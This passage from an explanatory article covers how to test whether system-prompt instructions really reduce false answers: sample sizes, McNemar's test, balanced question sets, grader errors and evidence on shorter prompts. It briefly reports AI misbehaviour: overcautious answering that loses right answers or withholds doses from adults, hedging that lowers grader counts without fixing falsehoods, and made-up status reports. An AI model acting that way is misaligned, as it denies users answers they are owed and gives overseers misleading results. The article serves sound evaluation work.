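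With the instruction, the company gave up 24 right answers to avoid 18 wrong ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good. The company might keep the instruction for questions about visas and drop it for questions about gift shops.

### Why 50 questions wouldn't settle it

With a tenth as many questions, the developers would expect about 6 false answers to fall to 4, with 3 repaired and 1 newly wrong. If the instruction had no effect, a split at least that uneven would still happen 62.5% of the time. Even if all four changes were repairs, *p* would be 0.125. Six changes, all in the same direction, are the fewest that would bring *p* below 0.05.

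A small eval can also make a helpful instruction look useless or harmful. If the instruction's true effect matched the 500-question result, a 50-question eval would show no improvement or an increase in false answers about a quarter of the time.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures "a great start." This is reasonable early in development, when a change often has a large effect. If an instruction fixed 15 of 50 answers and broke 2, *p* would be about 0.002. Anthropic says more mature agents may need larger evals to detect smaller effects.

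Questions drawn only from past failures also can't measure how many correct answers are lost when the model becomes more cautious, because the model got all of them wrong before. And because a model's answers vary, it will get some of these questions right on a second run with the same prompt. A developer who compares the new prompt's answers with the logged failures will wrongly attribute those improvements to the instruction, so the developer needs to rerun the old prompt too.

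Anthropic recommends running each task several times to reduce this kind of noise. Five runs of 100 questions are still less informative than 500 different questions, because a model that lacks a fact may get the question wrong in all five runs. One simple approach is to take each question's most common result and run McNemar's test on those results.

The more wordings a team tries, the more likely it is that one will appear to help by chance. If a team tests 20 useless instructions, the chance that at least one passes a significance test at the 5% level can be as high as 64%. The team should confirm the winner on questions it set aside at the start and didn't use while editing the prompt.

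### What the eval needs to contain

Anthropic warns that "one-sided evals create one-sided optimization." Its staff had this problem with web search in Claude's chat app. An eval that includes only questions requiring a search rewards a model that searches for everything, so they added questions Claude should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. An eval for abstention likewise needs both questions the model should answer and questions it should decline to answer.

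| Type of question | Example for the museum assistant | Good response | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | When does the museum close on Sundays? | The closing time in the documents | Too much caution |
| Unanswerable | Will a cello fit in the lockers? (The documents don't give their size.) | The documents don't say | Made-up details |
| False premise | Which bus goes to the museum's second building? (It has only one.) | There is only one building | Agreeing with the user's mistake |
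| Conflicting sources | When did the museum open? (The leaflet says 1923 and a newspaper says 1932.) | Both years, with their sources | Hiding the conflict |

OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* suggests collecting questions from real use, old logs and subject experts, and including misspelled or very short requests, such as a customer's one-word message "returns." Its example eval for answering questions about documents sets targets of at least 0.85 for context recall, over 0.7 for context precision, and positive ratings for at least 70% of answers. An assistant could meet all three targets and still make many false statements, because the first two usually measure whether the search found the right passages, and a user who doesn't know the answer may give a confident false one a good rating.

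Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations* advises matching the mix of questions to real use. This leaves few examples of rare cases. If one real question in 100 has a false premise, a 500-question eval would include only five. A team can instead include 100 such questions, report their results separately, and weight them at 1% in the overall score.

Every question also needs a clear answer key. Anthropic's test is whether two experts would independently reach the same verdict. For the conflicting dates, the team has to specify in the key whether "probably 1932" passes if the assistant doesn't mention the leaflet.

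### When the grader is wrong

Software can grade a year or a price cheaply, but exact matching may be too strict. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. The grading software marked "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…", and some tasks were unclear or impossible to reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed these problems and gave the model a less restrictive setup, its score rose to 95%.

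The guides suggest using a model to grade longer answers. OpenAI reports that strong model graders match human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other. But people can prefer a false answer, so this figure doesn't show how well a model detects false statements.

Even a fairly good grader can hide part of an improvement. If it catches 80% of false answers and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it will count about 70 false answers in the first run of the example and 56 or 57 in the second. The measured drop is

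18 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 13.5,

or three quarters of the real one.

The problem is worse when the instruction also changes the grader's error rate. Suppose the new prompt makes the assistant hedge but leaves all 60 false answers in place. If hedging makes the grader miss 40% of them instead of 20%, its count of false answers falls from 70 to 58, and the instruction appears to have removed 12. OpenAI warns that model graders favor longer answers, so an instruction that adds caveats could also score better just by making answers longer.

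OpenAI recommends that graders give pass-or-fail verdicts or compare two answers directly. The order of the answers can bias the grader, so each pair needs grading in both orders. Anthropic recommends letting the grader answer "Unknown" and generally grading with a different model from the one under test, although its sample code uses Claude Opus 5.5 for both.

Anthropic suggests scoring instructions with a separate grader for each quality, such as accuracy or tone. But RAND found that splitting the criteria consistently worked less well than simpler methods. A single rubric did best, reducing grading error by 9 to 25 percentage points, and in several cases it was at least as accurate as non-expert human graders.

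Both companies recommend checking a model grader against human judgments. The human reviewers shouldn't know which prompt produced each answer. In the worked example, they could start with the 42 questions that decided the test, then check a random sample of the others for false answers that the grader missed in both runs.

### The evidence for shorter prompts

With GPT-5.6, leaner system prompts raised OpenAI's coding-agent scores by roughly 10–15% and cut token use by 41–66% and costs by 33–67%. OpenAI calls these ranges "directional" and doesn't say how many runs they cover. It advises developers to start with a prompt that works, remove one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time, and rerun the same evals.

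Anthropic cut more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its more advanced models and found "no measurable loss" on its coding evals. Some of the old rules had conflicted with other instructions, so a single request could contain both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments." Anthropic replaced a list of rules about comments and documents with one sentence telling Claude to match the surrounding code.

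The 80% figure overstates how much guidance Claude lost, because Anthropic moved its instructions on code review and verification into separate files that Claude can load when needed. The shorter prompt may also suit only the strongest models. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting*, a newsletter post based on captured Claude Code prompts, reports a stripped-down version for Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but a full version of about 2,100 words for Claude Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5.

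"No measurable loss" also depends on how small a loss the evals could detect. Anthropic announced the cut in July 2026, three months after Claude Code's evals had missed the 3% drop. Anthropic may have improved the evals by then, but it doesn't say how many tasks they include. If one task in ten gets a different result under the two prompts, a team needs roughly 870 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point drop.

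Google gives similar advice without figures. Tom's Guide quotes its warning that Gemini 3 "may over-analyze" the elaborate prompts people wrote for older models.

### Does this apply to factual accuracy?

None of the guides discussed here reports a similar test for factual accuracy. Coding evals are a poor substitute because a model's code can still pass every test after a developer deletes the rule against made-up citations from the prompt.

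The closest evidence comes from two studies that ran the same questions with and without an accuracy instruction. With the Mount Sinai warning, GPT-5 accepted far fewer fake medical details. In *MisleadQA*, when the only document didn't apply to the question, telling models to answer only from the documents eliminated some wrong answers but many more right ones. Deleting an accuracy instruction can therefore bring back many false answers, many right ones, or both. Neither study tested removing an instruction from a long existing prompt, as a team upgrading its product would.

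Anthropic's guide for Claude Fable 5 supports cutting some instructions, warning that those written for earlier models are often too prescriptive and can make the output worse. But it also recommends adding an instruction that nearly eliminated made-up status reports.

The right wording can also depend on the model. Anthropic gives developers four wordings of its rule on children's medicine and tells them to copy the one for their model exactly. One wording adds that Claude should give adults asking about their own medicine the standard dose "as usual." Anthropic doesn't explain the addition, but that model may have started withholding doses from adults too. An eval with only questions about children would have missed this.

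Instructions can also come from outside the system prompt. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra is more sensitive to instructions in files it can read, and strongly recommends checking those files. If a team deletes a rule from the prompt but leaves a copy in one of them, the model can still read the rule, so the test doesn't show how the product performs without it.

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that removing an instruction is safe. With only 50 questions, almost any instruction would look unnecessary. It is better to decide beforehand how large an increase in false answers would be acceptable, say 2 percentage points. Suppose deleting a rule makes 14 of 500 answers newly wrong and corrects 11 others. The false-answer rate rises by only 0.6 points, but the 95% confidence interval extends from a 1.4-point fall to a 2.6-point rise, so the team can't rule out an unacceptable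 increase. With 2,000 questions and the same rates of change, the upper end would be about 1.6 points, which is below the limit, so the team could delete the rule.
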